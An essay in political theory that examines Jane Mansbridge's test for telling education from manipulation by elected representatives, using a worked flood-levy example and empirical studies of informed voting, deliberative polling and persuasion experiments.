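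In her reply, *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, Mansbridge (2011) proposed replacing the trustee model with the selection model, in which voters select, and when necessary replace, gyroscopic representatives who are relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions. She thus answers two of Rehfeld's questions but leaves the aim open, so her definition covers both the farmer's candidate and the public-spirited one. She also wanted a more relational approach, concerned with how representatives and constituents deal with each other.

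Rehfeld's scheme is better for describing what an individual legislator does. It would separate a member who follows her party leader from one who thinks for herself, and "gyroscopic" fits only the second well. But two legislators could match on all three of his questions even if one's voters knew exactly whom they were choosing and the other's were deceived. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what happened between the candidates and the voters, the relationship Mansbridge wanted to study.

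### Representing people in other districts

Lavi's *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective* quotes Mansbridge's definition of a surrogate as someone "with whom one has no electoral relationship", meaning a representative from another district. Mansbridge's example is Barney Frank, a gay member of Congress who represented a Massachusetts district from 1981 to 2013 and came out publicly in 1987, when very few American politicians had. He spoke for gay people across the country, including many whose own representatives were hostile to them. A gay man in rural Texas could write to Frank and feel that someone in Congress was on his side, but he couldn't vote for or against him.

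People who live outside the district can still give money. The political scientists James Gimpel, Frances Lee and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz reported in 2008 that a large share of individual donations to House candidates crossed district lines. Much of this money came from a small number of rich, well-educated areas and went to close races elsewhere. These donors can threaten to stop giving, a power the man in Texas lacks if he can't afford to give. A representative may therefore anticipate her donors' reactions much as she anticipates her voters', and the people in her district may not know it.

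Surrogates matter most where each district elects a single member, because everyone who voted for the loser ends up with a representative they didn't want. A country might have ten districts of 1,000 voters each, with 4,000 voters who share a minority view. If every district has 400 of them, they lose all ten seats and have no surrogate. If four districts have 700 each and the other six have 200 each, they win four seats. The 1,200 in the other six districts are outvoted there, but 40% of the legislature shares their view, the same as the group's share of voters.

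Surrogate representation has to be judged across the whole legislature, because comparing one representative with her own district would miss it. Votes settle conflicts of interest, so each side should have members roughly in proportion to its numbers in the population. When the legislature is deliberating, all the relevant perspectives should be heard, but strict proportions aren't necessary, since one person can sometimes supply a perspective that everyone else has missed.

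In July 1993, the US Senate voted on whether to renew a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included a Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun of Illinois, the only black senator, moved to kill the measure and lost by 52 votes to 48. She then spoke at length about what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves. The Senate voted again the same day and killed the measure by 75 to 25. Black Americans were about 12% of the population but only 1% of the Senate, yet their perspective got a hearing and changed the result. A speech would probably have changed far fewer votes if the senators' own states had stood to lose money.

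Surrogate representation is harder to define in other electoral systems. In Israel and the Netherlands, the whole country effectively votes as one district, so no member of parliament comes from another district. A Dutch voter can still feel that someone from a party she didn't vote for speaks for her, but researchers need a different definition to count that as surrogate representation. Harsgor and Lavi compare it across countries in *Surrogate representation*.

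### Who can answer back

A single legislator can represent people in all of these ways. Frank had to keep his Massachusetts voters content, he had strong convictions of his own, and gay people in other states looked to him too. But each kind of representation gives the legislator different opportunities to influence people and gives those people different chances to respond.

| Form | Whom she can influence | When | How they can answer back |
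|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Voters in her district | Between elections, until Time 3 | They can question her and vote at Time 3, though she may have changed the opinions they vote on |
| Gyroscopic | People deciding whether to choose her | Mainly before they first elect her | They can question her during the campaign and replace her later |
| Surrogate | Sympathisers and donors anywhere | At any time | They can write to her or criticise her in public, and donors can stop giving |

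A voter deceived by a gyroscopic candidate can vote against her next time, but first he has to notice the deception, and he chose her partly so that he wouldn't have to keep watching her. A surrogate representative's followers have the weakest remedy, because they can't vote in her district. But unless they have money to give, she also has less to gain from misleading them than from misleading her own voters.

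## Mansbridge's test for telling education from manipulation

An anticipatory representative has a lot to gain from changing her voters' minds between elections. Mansbridge does not object to this in itself, but she asks whether the representative is educating voters or manipulating them. For Mansbridge, influence counts as education only if it works by arguments on the merits and serves the interests of the people it influences.

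An argument on the merits gives someone a reason that bears on the question she is deciding. The cost of repairing the town's swimming pool bears on whether to keep it, but a threat to close the library if residents won't sell the pool does not. A repair cost that a councillor made up looks like a reason only to people who don't know it was made up.

Under the interest condition, the councillor has educated the 200 residents who changed their minds only if selling the pool is better for them than keeping it.

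Neither condition mentions the representative's intentions. This is convenient because nobody can see her motives, but the argument condition is hard to apply without knowing what she believed. Suppose a surveyor misplaced a decimal point and the councillor printed his figure in good faith. Few people would accuse her of manipulating residents, even though they read exactly what they would have read if she had made the figure up. So the argument condition needs some rule about sincerity, at least that she must not offer reasons she knows to be false. The condition doesn't require her to be unselfish, so she could meet it by explaining the repair costs accurately just to keep her seat.

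### The theories of power behind it

Mansbridge cites much of a long debate about power. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. By that definition, a good teacher has power over her pupils in the same sense that a mugger has power over his victim. Later writers wanted to distinguish the two but disagreed about how.

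Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, writing in 1963, looked at why a person complies. They used "power" for cases where a person gives in to a threat, as a mugger's victim does, but still makes a choice. They treated manipulation as a kind of force, because someone who doesn't realise she is being manipulated never gets to choose. They used "authority" for cases where a person complies because a command seems reasonable by her own values. This is close to Mansbridge's argument condition, since authority differs from manipulation in whether the person can see and weigh the reasons.

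In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes held that one person exercises power over another by affecting her in a way contrary to her interests, and that the most effective way to do this is to shape what she wants so that she never complains. He was unsure whether persuading someone with good reasons counts as power, because she accepts the reasons freely. In the second edition (2005), he said it had been a mistake to define power by its harm, since people can use power over others to benefit them. If his later view is right, it would be odd to require harm for manipulation, since manipulation is one way of using power.

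Thomas Wartenberg, in *The Forms of Power* (1990), described a beneficial kind of power that he called transformative. A parent or teacher uses her power over a child to make the child more capable, until the child no longer needs her. This suggests a more demanding idea of education than Mansbridge's two conditions. A leaflet that taught residents to read a flood map would meet Wartenberg's standard better than one that only gave them the right conclusion.

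The sources treat intention differently. Jack Nagel defined power in 1975 as a causal relation between someone's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself, so a person can have power without trying to use it. This definition fits Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. Jürgen Habermas, by contrast, made the speaker's orientation central. He distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding using claims that anyone present could challenge, from strategic action, in which each tries to get the result he wants. He reserved "manipulation" for hidden strategic action in which the speaker knows she is deceiving people, and used "systematically distorted communication" for cases in which she has also deceived herself.

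Bachrach and Baratz, like Habermas, were mostly interested in how one person influences another, while Lukes in 1974 was interested in whether the person influenced ends up worse off. A test that uses both criteria gives a clear answer only when the two agree.

### Interests as enlightened preferences

The interest condition needs an account of interests. Present wants won't do, because the representative may have created them herself.

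Mansbridge equates interests with enlightened preferences. In *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1983), she explained these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice before making it. William Connolly, whom she also cites, had proposed something similar in 1972. He held that one policy is more in a person's interest than another if she would choose it for herself after experiencing the results of both. Nobody can live through every option before choosing, but researchers have used surveys to try to estimate what better-informed voters would want.

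Suppose a woman called Ruth lives near a river and opposes a levy for flood protection because she believes the river has never reached her street. Old maps show that it has, so if she wants a dry house, she would probably support the levy once she had seen them. The town's engineer thinks she should also move uphill. Ruth might study the same maps, understand the risk as well as he does, and stay because she has spent forty years on her garden. The engineer knows better than Ruth how often the river floods, but not how much the garden is worth to her. Her enlightened preference is the one she would hold if she had accurate beliefs about the river and weighed the risk for herself.

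This also separates enlightened preferences from paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, someone acts paternalistically if he interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. The engineer who shows Ruth the maps doesn't interfere with her liberty or autonomy, but if he had her house condemned for her own good, he would meet all three conditions. A representative can think about what Ruth would want if she knew more without being paternalistic. The danger is that she will rely on her guess and stop asking Ruth.

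Bradley and Chen needed an idea like this to describe Democrats as representing older people who opposed the Affordable Care Act. Correcting mistakes about Medicare might have changed some of those people's minds, but it would not have answered someone who understood the law and objected to the federal government doing more. If that person would still object however much they learned, the objection is part of their enlightened preferences.

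Perfect information might change a person so much that her preferences would no longer be a good guide for her actual self. If Ruth already knew everything about floods, for example, she would have no use for a leaflet about them. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to read the leaflet.

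Defining manipulation as influence that goes against people's enlightened preferences would also be circular. Enlightened preferences can't include wants planted by trickery, so we need to know what manipulation is before we can identify those preferences. To avoid the circle, we need to identify at least some manipulation by its method alone, without mentioning interests.

### Four versions of a flood levy

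Ruth's representative wants to build an embankment. A serious flood would cause £10,000 of damage to a typical house near the river, and the embankment would prevent it. Every household in the town would pay £60 a year for twenty years.

If the chance of a serious flood is 1 in 50 each year, the embankment saves the owner of a house near the river an average of £200 a year, or £140 after the levy. If the chance is 1 in 500, the saving is only £20 and the owner loses £40 a year. In each version below, the people near the river start out opposed, and the representative persuades them by telling them how likely a flood is.

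| Version | What she tells them | True chance | What she believes | Yearly result for a house near the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound case | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Gains £140 |
| Honest mistake | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | Loses £40 |
| Useful lie | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | Gains £140 |
| Fraud | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | Loses £40 |

The sound case meets both conditions. In the fraud, the representative has read a survey that puts the chance at 1 in 500, but she hides it and quotes an older one because her brother owns the firm that will build the embankment. The fraud fails both conditions. But voters hear the same figure in the sound case, the honest mistake and the fraud, so they can't tell the three apart by listening to her.

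In the case of the honest mistake, the representative hired good engineers, published their report and answered questions about it. Years later, better measurements showed that the chance had been 1 in 500. She gave people the best arguments available, but they paid for something that wasn't worth the money.

A defender of the test could say that the representative tried to educate voters and failed. Similarly, a teacher who relies on a misprinted atlas and sincerely tells her class that Sydney is the capital of Australia hasn't taught them the capital. The defender's reply is reasonable, but we wouldn't say that the teacher had manipulated her class either. So the defender has to allow for influence that is neither education nor manipulation.

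The defender could instead judge interests by the evidence available at the time. Given the engineers' report, the levy was a sensible purchase, so the honest mistake counts as education. This departs from the idea of perfect information, but the sound case already gives a good reason to do so. Even if the true chance of a serious flood is 1 in 50 a year, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none will come in twenty years. Residents would then know that they had each paid £1,200 for an embankment they never needed. If enlightened preferences include knowing how things turned out, the sound case fails the interest condition about two times out of three. That can't be right, since buying fire insurance can be in your interests even if your house never burns down.

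So we should probably judge by risks, not outcomes. It is less clear whether to use the true risk or the best estimate anyone could have made. We need the true risk to judge whether the levy was worth the money, and the best estimate to judge whether the representative did anything wrong. The interest condition was meant to be about the voters, which favours the true risk. If we use the true risk, the two conditions give different results for the honest mistake.

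They also disagree about the useful lie. The representative knows that the chance is 1 in 50 and that the levy is worth paying, but she has noticed that people dismiss a risk that small, so she says 1 in 10. Ruth changes her mind and supports the levy. Her new preference matches her enlightened one, because she would also have supported the levy if she had known the truth, but she reached it through a false belief.

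One defence is to deny that the lie served the person deceived. Perhaps everyone has an interest in making up their own mind from accurate information, so any deception harms them, whatever else it does. This view is attractive, but it makes every lie fail the interest condition, so in cases of deception that condition adds nothing to the argument condition. A more practical defence is that people who discover the lie may ignore the representative the next time she tells them to leave their homes. This harm would be real, but it depends on discovery.

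It seems simpler to admit that the lie was both manipulative and good for Ruth. If the representative lied only for the residents' good, and deceiving them interferes with their autonomy, the lie was also paternalistic. The residents might later forgive her, but they could be glad to have the embankment without being glad that she lied.

The middle versions show that we can't define manipulation as whatever fails to be education, because the honest mistake would then count as manipulation, which is very hard to believe. We also can't define it as influence that fails both conditions, because the useful lie would then not count. The most plausible repair is to use the argument condition, including the rule about sincerity, to judge whether the representative manipulated anyone, and the interest condition to judge whether she left them better or worse off. Education can still require both conditions.

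### Manipulation that does no harm

Most philosophers who write about manipulation outside politics would accept this repair, because they don't think manipulation has to harm anyone. Patricia Greenspan discusses the scene in which Tom Sawyer pretends to love whitewashing a fence, a chore he has to do. His friends end up doing it for him and even pay him to let them. Tom tricks them, but they have a pleasant enough afternoon. Greenspan says this might be considered benign manipulation.

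Accounts of how manipulation works fall roughly into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A broadcast that made residents anxious with a sound too low for them to notice would do this. The useful lie would not, because Ruth reasons well from the false figure the representative gave her. If the chance really were 1 in 10, she would be right to support the levy.

Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, and these fit the lie better. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator herself thinks they should be. The lie qualifies because the representative wants Ruth to believe the risk is 1 in 10 but thinks Ruth should believe it is 1 in 50. Noggle's account also covers a representative who says nothing false but shows residents a genuine photograph of a flooded street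 to make them more frightened than she thinks the risk warrants. It excludes the honest mistake, and also a representative who has repeated "1 in 10" so often that she now believes it. She misinforms residents as much as a liar would, and Habermas's idea of distorted communication seems to describe her better than manipulation does.

The remaining family involves pressure. A campaigner might call at Ruth's door every evening, or tell her that everyone else on the street has signed the petition and that the old man opposite will lose his home if she doesn't sign. Ruth might then sign without coming to believe anything false or changing her mind about the levy.

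Some philosophers argue that a person can manipulate others using only good arguments. For example, the representative might not care about floods. She wants the embankment because it will carry a cycle path that will raise the value of her house, and she talks about floods because she knows this will persuade people. Her figures are accurate and the levy is worth paying, so she meets both of Mansbridge's conditions. Residents might still feel used if they learned about the house.

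Whether voters should object depends partly on the representative's role. People expect a politician to choose arguments that will win, and they can allow for that. They would have more reason to object if the town's engineer did the same, because they rely on him to tell them everything that matters. But a representative who says she is only passing on the engineer's findings asks people to trust her in the same way, so she ought to tell them about the house.

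### Whose interests?

In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, the political theorist Lisa Disch (2011) argued instead that representatives mobilise people and help to form the groups and demands they then represent. Her approach leads to two objections to Mansbridge's test. The first is that interests can't be used to decide whether voters were educated or manipulated, because interests are part of what politics is about.

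Her later book, *Making Constituencies*, takes this further. According to a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), representing interests presupposes that citizens settle their preferences before they engage with politics. Disch doubts that they do. She describes a "constituency paradox", in which representation has to start from constituencies and interests that take shape only through representation. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, she says that people want both to control their representatives and for them to be creative. A representative who did exactly what people already wanted would never help them discover that they wanted something else.

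The levy example hid this problem because it covered only houses near the river. Suppose 700 of the town's 1,000 households live there and the other 300 live on a hill. Each household on the hill pays £60 a year, though its house will never flood. The representative says, "We are a river town, and we look after each other." Her opponent says that people on the hill are paying for other people's decision to buy cheap houses on a flood plain. Neither has lied. A hill resident may want to pay if he thinks of himself as a neighbour and may not if he thinks of himself as a taxpayer, and more information about the river won't settle which of these he is.

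With a true chance of 1 in 50, the households near the river gain £98,000 a year between them and those on the hill lose £18,000, so the town gains £80,000 overall. But the interest condition applies to each person whose mind the representative changed, and a large gain for Ruth doesn't show that the levy was good for a man on the hill. The same speech could educate Ruth but not him. It could educate him too if, knowing all the facts, he would still choose to help his neighbours.

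Mansbridge concedes that interests are contested. She cites W. B. Gallie, who argued that people will go on disagreeing about how to use certain concepts, such as art and democracy, even when they argue in good faith. Her best reply to Disch is that a standard people disagree about can still settle some cases. Courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care, but driving drunk at ninety miles an hour doesn't qualify. Similarly, under the fraudulent levy, a household near the river loses £40 a year and one on the hill loses £60, and hardly any view of their interests would make this good for them.

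This reply works only if people agree about what they would give up. Lukes used the example of Gary, Indiana, a steel town Matthew Crenson had studied, which was slow to regulate pollution from its mills. Lukes thought it safe to say that people would rather not be poisoned, provided they could have cleaner air without losing their jobs. If they had to choose, residents who fully understood the pollution might still disagree about whether to accept it. Courts also have a judge who isn't a party to the case, whereas people arguing over whether a politician served her voters' interests usually want her to win or lose.

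Still, Disch needs the idea of interests herself. In the interview she says that democracy should meet the interests of broad parts of the population, and she gives leaded petrol as one example. She says Americans in the 1970s were not thinking about the lead in their petrol until other people raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. She regards this as acceptable mobilisation. The example is persuasive largely because lead is poisonous, and people who knew that would want less of it in the air. If campaigners had used the same methods to get people to pay more for leaded petrol, we would judge them differently.

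### Can people who want to win give honest arguments?

Disch's second objection is that politicians speak in order to win. They choose slogans that will get attention and frame disputes in ways they expect will win a majority. If education requires them to stop doing this, very little of what they say can count as education, and a test that treats ordinary political speech as suspect misdescribes politics.

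Disch also has a democratic reason for wanting representatives to help form constituencies. People rarely organise themselves in large numbers, and the richest are the most likely to do so, when they think their property is at risk. If representatives waited for everyone else to form clear demands unprompted, they would hear mainly from the rich. She therefore tolerates more of what might look like manipulation to someone who expects constituencies to form by themselves. "Medicare for All", for example, is a slogan rather than an argument, but it gives people who hadn't thought about health insurance something to support.

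The best reply separates the speaker's motive from her method. A defence lawyer wants to win, and she can do so by showing that the witness was in another city. Likewise, a representative may make a sound case for the levy only to win votes, and her argument about the river is as good as it would be if she didn't care about the election. This reply means giving up Habermas's requirement that speakers aim at understanding rather than success. If the test included that requirement, most politicians would fail it most of the time, and Disch's complaint would be fair. The argument condition requires only relevant reasons and a speaker who isn't lying about them.

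Disch agrees that there is a line between education and manipulation. Her clear case of manipulation is the search for weapons before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Relying on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she says that American and British leaders had already decided on war and then staged an investigation to make it look legitimate. She thinks this was worse than lying because they pretended to investigate. Both governments denied having decided so early, but if her account is right, the search fails the argument condition whether or not the war was in anyone's interests. She adds that the search led people to agree to a war they might not have thought worth the money or the lives. This claim about what people would have wanted if they had known the truth is very close to an appeal to enlightened preferences.

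A slogan is harder to judge by this method because it mostly draws attention to an issue without giving reasons. A defender of the method could instead judge what the politician says once people are listening, such as whether she answers honestly when asked how Medicare for All would be paid for. But the slogan has already influenced people who never ask, and many voters may hear only the slogan.

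The argument condition also has trouble with a speaker who says only true things but leaves out relevant facts. The representative could tell people on the hill, accurately, that a serious flood has a 1 in 50 chance each year and would cause £10,000 of damage to a typical house near the river. If she doesn't mention that their own houses are safe, she probably misleads very few of them, because most already know it. If she also leaves out a cheaper plan to widen the channel upstream, which would protect the same houses for £25 a year, she may mislead nearly everyone without saying anything false. A strict defender of the condition could say that an argument on the merits has to mention the main alternative. Few campaign speeches would then pass, because politicians usually leave it to their opponents to mention alternatives.

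## Applying the test to real voters

Mansbridge's test is useful in practice only if someone can tell whether a representative has passed it. In *Constituency Deliberation* (2015), the political theorist Michael James argued that it is empirically impossible to tell legitimate education from manipulation.

James starts from the norm behind most research on representation, that representatives should respond to interests their constituents already have. But representatives help create those interests, a problem Disch calls the constituency paradox. Deliberative theorists try to escape the paradox by letting representatives shape people's interests as long as they educate them. James replies that this doesn't help if we can't tell when representatives are educating people. He also doubts that competition between politicians, or the public's freedom to challenge them, is enough to make representation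 democratic. For example, two rival councillors could both mislead a town about its swimming pool.

James calls his alternative "constituency deliberation." It doesn't require representatives to follow interests that people had beforehand, and it accepts that politicians often speak strategically. A representative usually has more influence over her constituents than they have over her, but James wants the influence to run in both directions. He would judge the system as a whole, and his reforms aim to give constituents room to respond when someone claims to represent their interests. *Two Concepts of Constituency*, a companion article, proposes assigning citizens at random to permanent constituencies. Each would elect five representatives by the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A group of just over a sixth of a constituency's voters would be sure to win a seat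 if its members all ranked the same candidate first. Representatives whose constituents lived all over the country would also gain little by promising a local project such as a bridge, and James hopes they would talk about the national interest instead.

Several studies bear on James's claim. Some researchers have estimated what better-informed voters would want, which the interest condition depends on. Others have tested whether politicians' arguments are what changes people's minds.

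### Simulating informed voters

In the early 1990s many political scientists thought that voters' ignorance did little harm. Voters could use shortcuts, such as party labels, to vote as they would have if they had known more, and any remaining mistakes might cancel out across millions of people. Larry Bartels tested both ideas in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992.

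After each interview, the interviewer had rated how much the person seemed to know about politics on a five-point scale. Bartels turned this into a score *I* between 0 and 1. He then estimated how people's votes depended on their social and demographic characteristics, and let the pattern differ between informed and uninformed people. For a single characteristic *x*, such as income, his model looks like this:

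Probability of voting Republican = Φ[*I*(*a* + *bx*) + (1 − *I*)(*c* + *dx*)]

The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The numbers *a* and *b* describe fully informed voters, and *c* and *d* describe completely uninformed ones. Bartels estimated all four from the surveys. He then set *I* to 1 for everybody and kept their other characteristics the same to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed.

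The flood levy is a simpler case. Suppose half the households near the river and half of those on the hill are well informed. Information makes people near the river more likely to support the levy and people on the hill less likely to.

| Group | Households | Support if well informed | Support if poorly informed | Actual supporters | Simulated supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the river | 700 | 70% | 50% | 420 | 490 |
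| On the hill | 300 | 20% | 40% | 90 | 60 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | | | 510 | 550 |

The simulation changes the chance of supporting the levy by 20 percentage points for each of the 500 poorly informed households, which is an average of 10 points across the town. Total support rises by only 4 points because the two groups move in opposite directions. If the groups had been the same size, the total wouldn't have changed.

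Bartels found that voters' mistakes only partly cancelled out in the real elections. The average voter's chance of supporting a candidate was about ten percentage points away from what he estimated it would be if that voter were fully informed. Across the electorate, incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better. Bartels's later *How smart is the American voter?* describes people's actual choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. The incumbents' advantage is worrying because they have had a whole term to influence voters, but the simulation can't show that they caused the ignorance that helped them.

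The method assumes that a poorly informed person who learned more would vote like well-informed people who resemble her in the ways the survey recorded. Ruth, who won't leave her house by the river because of her garden, would get the same estimate as a neighbour of the same age and income, because the survey has no question about gardens. People who follow politics may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as being more attached to a party.

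The simulation can also count the effects of manipulation as effects of information. If the councillor's invented repair costs reached mainly the residents who read her newsletter, an interviewer might judge those residents well informed. The model would then predict that everyone else would agree with them if better informed.

The results also depend on what the model includes. When researchers extended Bartels's method to cover turnout, they found that more knowledge would mainly make people more likely to vote and strengthen the leanings they already had. Some people would change their vote, but these changes would largely cancel out.

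### A weekend in Dallas

A Deliberative Poll is another way to find out what informed people would want. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

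The participants read arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views had checked the material. Participants discussed it in moderated groups of about 13 and put their groups' questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They did not have to reach a joint decision, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, which should have reduced the pressure to go along with the group. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions over the same period but had no briefing or discussions.

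Republicans and Democrats had started out far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many people on each side taking the most extreme position available. Some of the largest changes were on these:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
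| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The control group barely changed, so events in the news probably don't explain the results.

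The control group got neither the information nor the discussion, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Fishkin and colleagues note that earlier Deliberative Polls that separated the two found little or no change among people who only received information. This fits poorly with the idea that enlightened preferences are mainly what people would want if they knew more. Perhaps people don't think hard about a briefing until they have to discuss it with someone who disagrees. Or perhaps meeting people changes whom they sympathise with. Many of the participants in Dallas had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and their experiences came up in the groups.

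Experiments with door-to-door canvassers offer some evidence that personal stories matter. Canvassers who used only arguments about immigration had no effect on voters' attitudes. When the conversations were otherwise identical but canvassers also exchanged stories with voters without judging them, the voters became less hostile to unauthorised immigrants, and the change lasted at least four months. It isn't obvious whether a story counts as an argument on the merits. Someone deciding what she thinks of deportation has good reason to find out what it does to a family, but one family's story may affect her more than it should.

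A Deliberative Poll also depends on its organisers having chosen the right materials, experts and moderators. In Dallas, the organisers tried to be balanced, but opinion on immigration still moved strongly toward the more sympathetic side. Supporters of stricter rules could say that the weekend was slanted, while supporters of looser rules could say that the better arguments won. Democratic support for several expensive proposals fell, which is some evidence against a simple bias to the left, but it doesn't settle why opinion on immigration moved.

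It is also unclear how long an opinion has to last to count as enlightened. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that more than a year later the two groups still differed sharply in how they intended to vote. PolicyEd, a teaching site run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, asks students why participants ultimately went back to their old views. If a Republican wanted to admit more refugees on Sunday and fewer the next year, her questionnaire answers would not show whether she had forgotten some good arguments or had got carried away in Dallas and thought better of it at home.

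Even so, a town could use a Deliberative Poll to check a representative's influence. Suppose support for selling the swimming pool rose from 40% to 60% of residents after a councillor's newsletter. The town could then bring together a sample of residents who had never seen the newsletter for a weekend of balanced discussion. If 60% of them favoured the sale afterwards, the councillor had probably moved opinion in roughly the direction that better information would have. If only 30% did, she had moved it the other way. But this checks only the interest condition, so a newsletter with invented repair costs could pass if the real costs would have persuaded just as many people.

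### Letters with more reasons and fewer

The argument condition concerns how people came to change their minds. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested this with eight Democratic state legislators from the Midwest. They surveyed voters to find out which of their legislator's positions each voter did not share. The legislator then wrote to some of those voters, chosen at random, defending one of those positions. About a week later, a seemingly unrelated telephone survey asked the voters for their opinions again.

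In the first experiment, in 2013, one legislator sent letters to some voters but not others. Voters who got a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue, which is a large effect for one letter. If the councillor's newsletter had the same effect on the 600 residents who wanted to keep the pool, it would win over about 39 of them, far fewer than the 200 in the example.

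The second experiment involved seven other legislators and 17 issues, including the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. Each voter received one of three letters. The first, a control, introduced the legislator and took no position. The second stated a position with almost no justification, and the third gave the same position with fuller arguments. For example, one legislator wanted the state to run a pension plan for private-sector workers. The second letter said little more than that workers should have access to such a plan and that it would benefit them and their families. The third explained that the state's plan for its own employees was solvent and had served them for decades, and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings.

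The thin letter moved voters toward the legislator's position by 0.039 and the fuller one by 0.022, on a scale where 0 is disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 is being unsure and 1 is agreeing. Neither the fuller letter's effect nor the difference between the two letters could be distinguished from zero. The extra reasons didn't visibly help, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

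Voters also didn't punish legislators for disagreeing with them. People who had opposed a position and then got a letter defending it rated the legislator no worse than similar people who got the control letter. This was true even when the letter gave almost no reasons. The legislators were surprised at how well the letters worked.

If the reasons really made little difference, it matters exactly what the argument condition requires. If it requires only that the legislator give relevant reasons, the fuller letter passes and the thin one mostly fails, although they changed opinions by similar amounts. If it requires that the reasons change people's minds, the fuller letter didn't educate many people either, because most of those who changed their minds after reading it would have done so without the reasons. This stricter reading fits better with the idea of influence through argument.

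This doesn't mean the letters were manipulative. A voter who thinks her legislator is honest and knows more about pensions than she does has a sensible reason to take his word on the subject. Broockman and Butler point out that such deference need not be blind. But only 20% of the control group in the second experiment had heard of their legislator, so most voters can't have had much evidence that he deserved their trust.

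Deference can also weaken a legislator's incentive to be honest. If a bare announcement works about as well as a careful explanation, she has less reason to explain. Voters who would accept a sound claim from her without checking it might also accept a false one.

The experiment has limits that matter for this conclusion. Broockman and Butler compared letters that gave more reasons with letters that gave fewer, but they didn't test bad arguments against good ones. Only about 60% of the voters they asked remembered getting a letter, and some who did may not have read far enough to reach the arguments. Nobody sent the voters letters arguing the other side. Broockman and Butler also expect that voters may react differently on moral issues or issues they care about personally.

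Other experiments suggest that content can matter more. In *Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that opinion articles moved readers on the issues they discussed but had very small and insignificant effects on other issues. They took this as a sign that readers had understood the arguments and been persuaded by them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a letter that merely announces a position on pensions would also affect opinions about pensions and little else. In *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson randomly assigned canvassers in British Columbia to campaign with messages or with endorsements, and found that both worked. They found little evidence that the endorser's identity mattered, which is hard to explain if people defer because they trust a particular person.

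### Meeting a member of Congress

Unlike a letter, a meeting lets people question a politician. For *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (2015), Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues ran online town halls between sitting members of Congress and their constituents. In 2006, twelve House members held 19 sessions on immigration, with about 20 people in each. In 2008, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan met 175 people to discuss terrorism and the treatment of detainees.

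Everyone in the comparison had agreed to take part and received nonpartisan background reading. The researchers also invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a session. At the session, constituents typed questions, a screener removed duplicates and posted the rest roughly in the order they arrived, and the member answered aloud. A week later the researchers surveyed both groups. Because both had the same reading, any difference between them came from the session.

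Some people didn't turn up, so Minozzi and colleagues estimated the effect on those who would attend if invited. They put all the answers on scales from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | House members, 2006 | Senator Levin, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the main issue discussed | +0.144 (path to citizenship) | +0.092 (waterboarding) |
| Agreement on an issue hardly discussed | +0.033 (legal immigration) | −0.054 (closing Guantánamo) |
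| Trust in the politician | +0.118 | +0.105 |
| Approval | +0.076 | +0.107 |
| Intention to vote for the politician | +0.138 | +0.105 |
| Reported vote in November | +0.098 | +0.131 |

If participants had simply come to like the politician and adopted all of his views, they should also have moved toward him on issues that hardly came up. They didn't clearly do so, which suggests that what he said about the main issue mattered. People in the 2006 sessions also learned more about immigration than people who only did the reading. We would expect both findings if the members had educated their constituents.

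But we can't tell from the sessions whether people were influenced by good reasons or by something else. Minozzi and colleagues mention reasons, authority and emotion as possible mechanisms and leave sorting them out to later research. A senator who talks movingly about torture for half an hour might change minds about waterboarding but not about Guantánamo, whatever the quality of his arguments.

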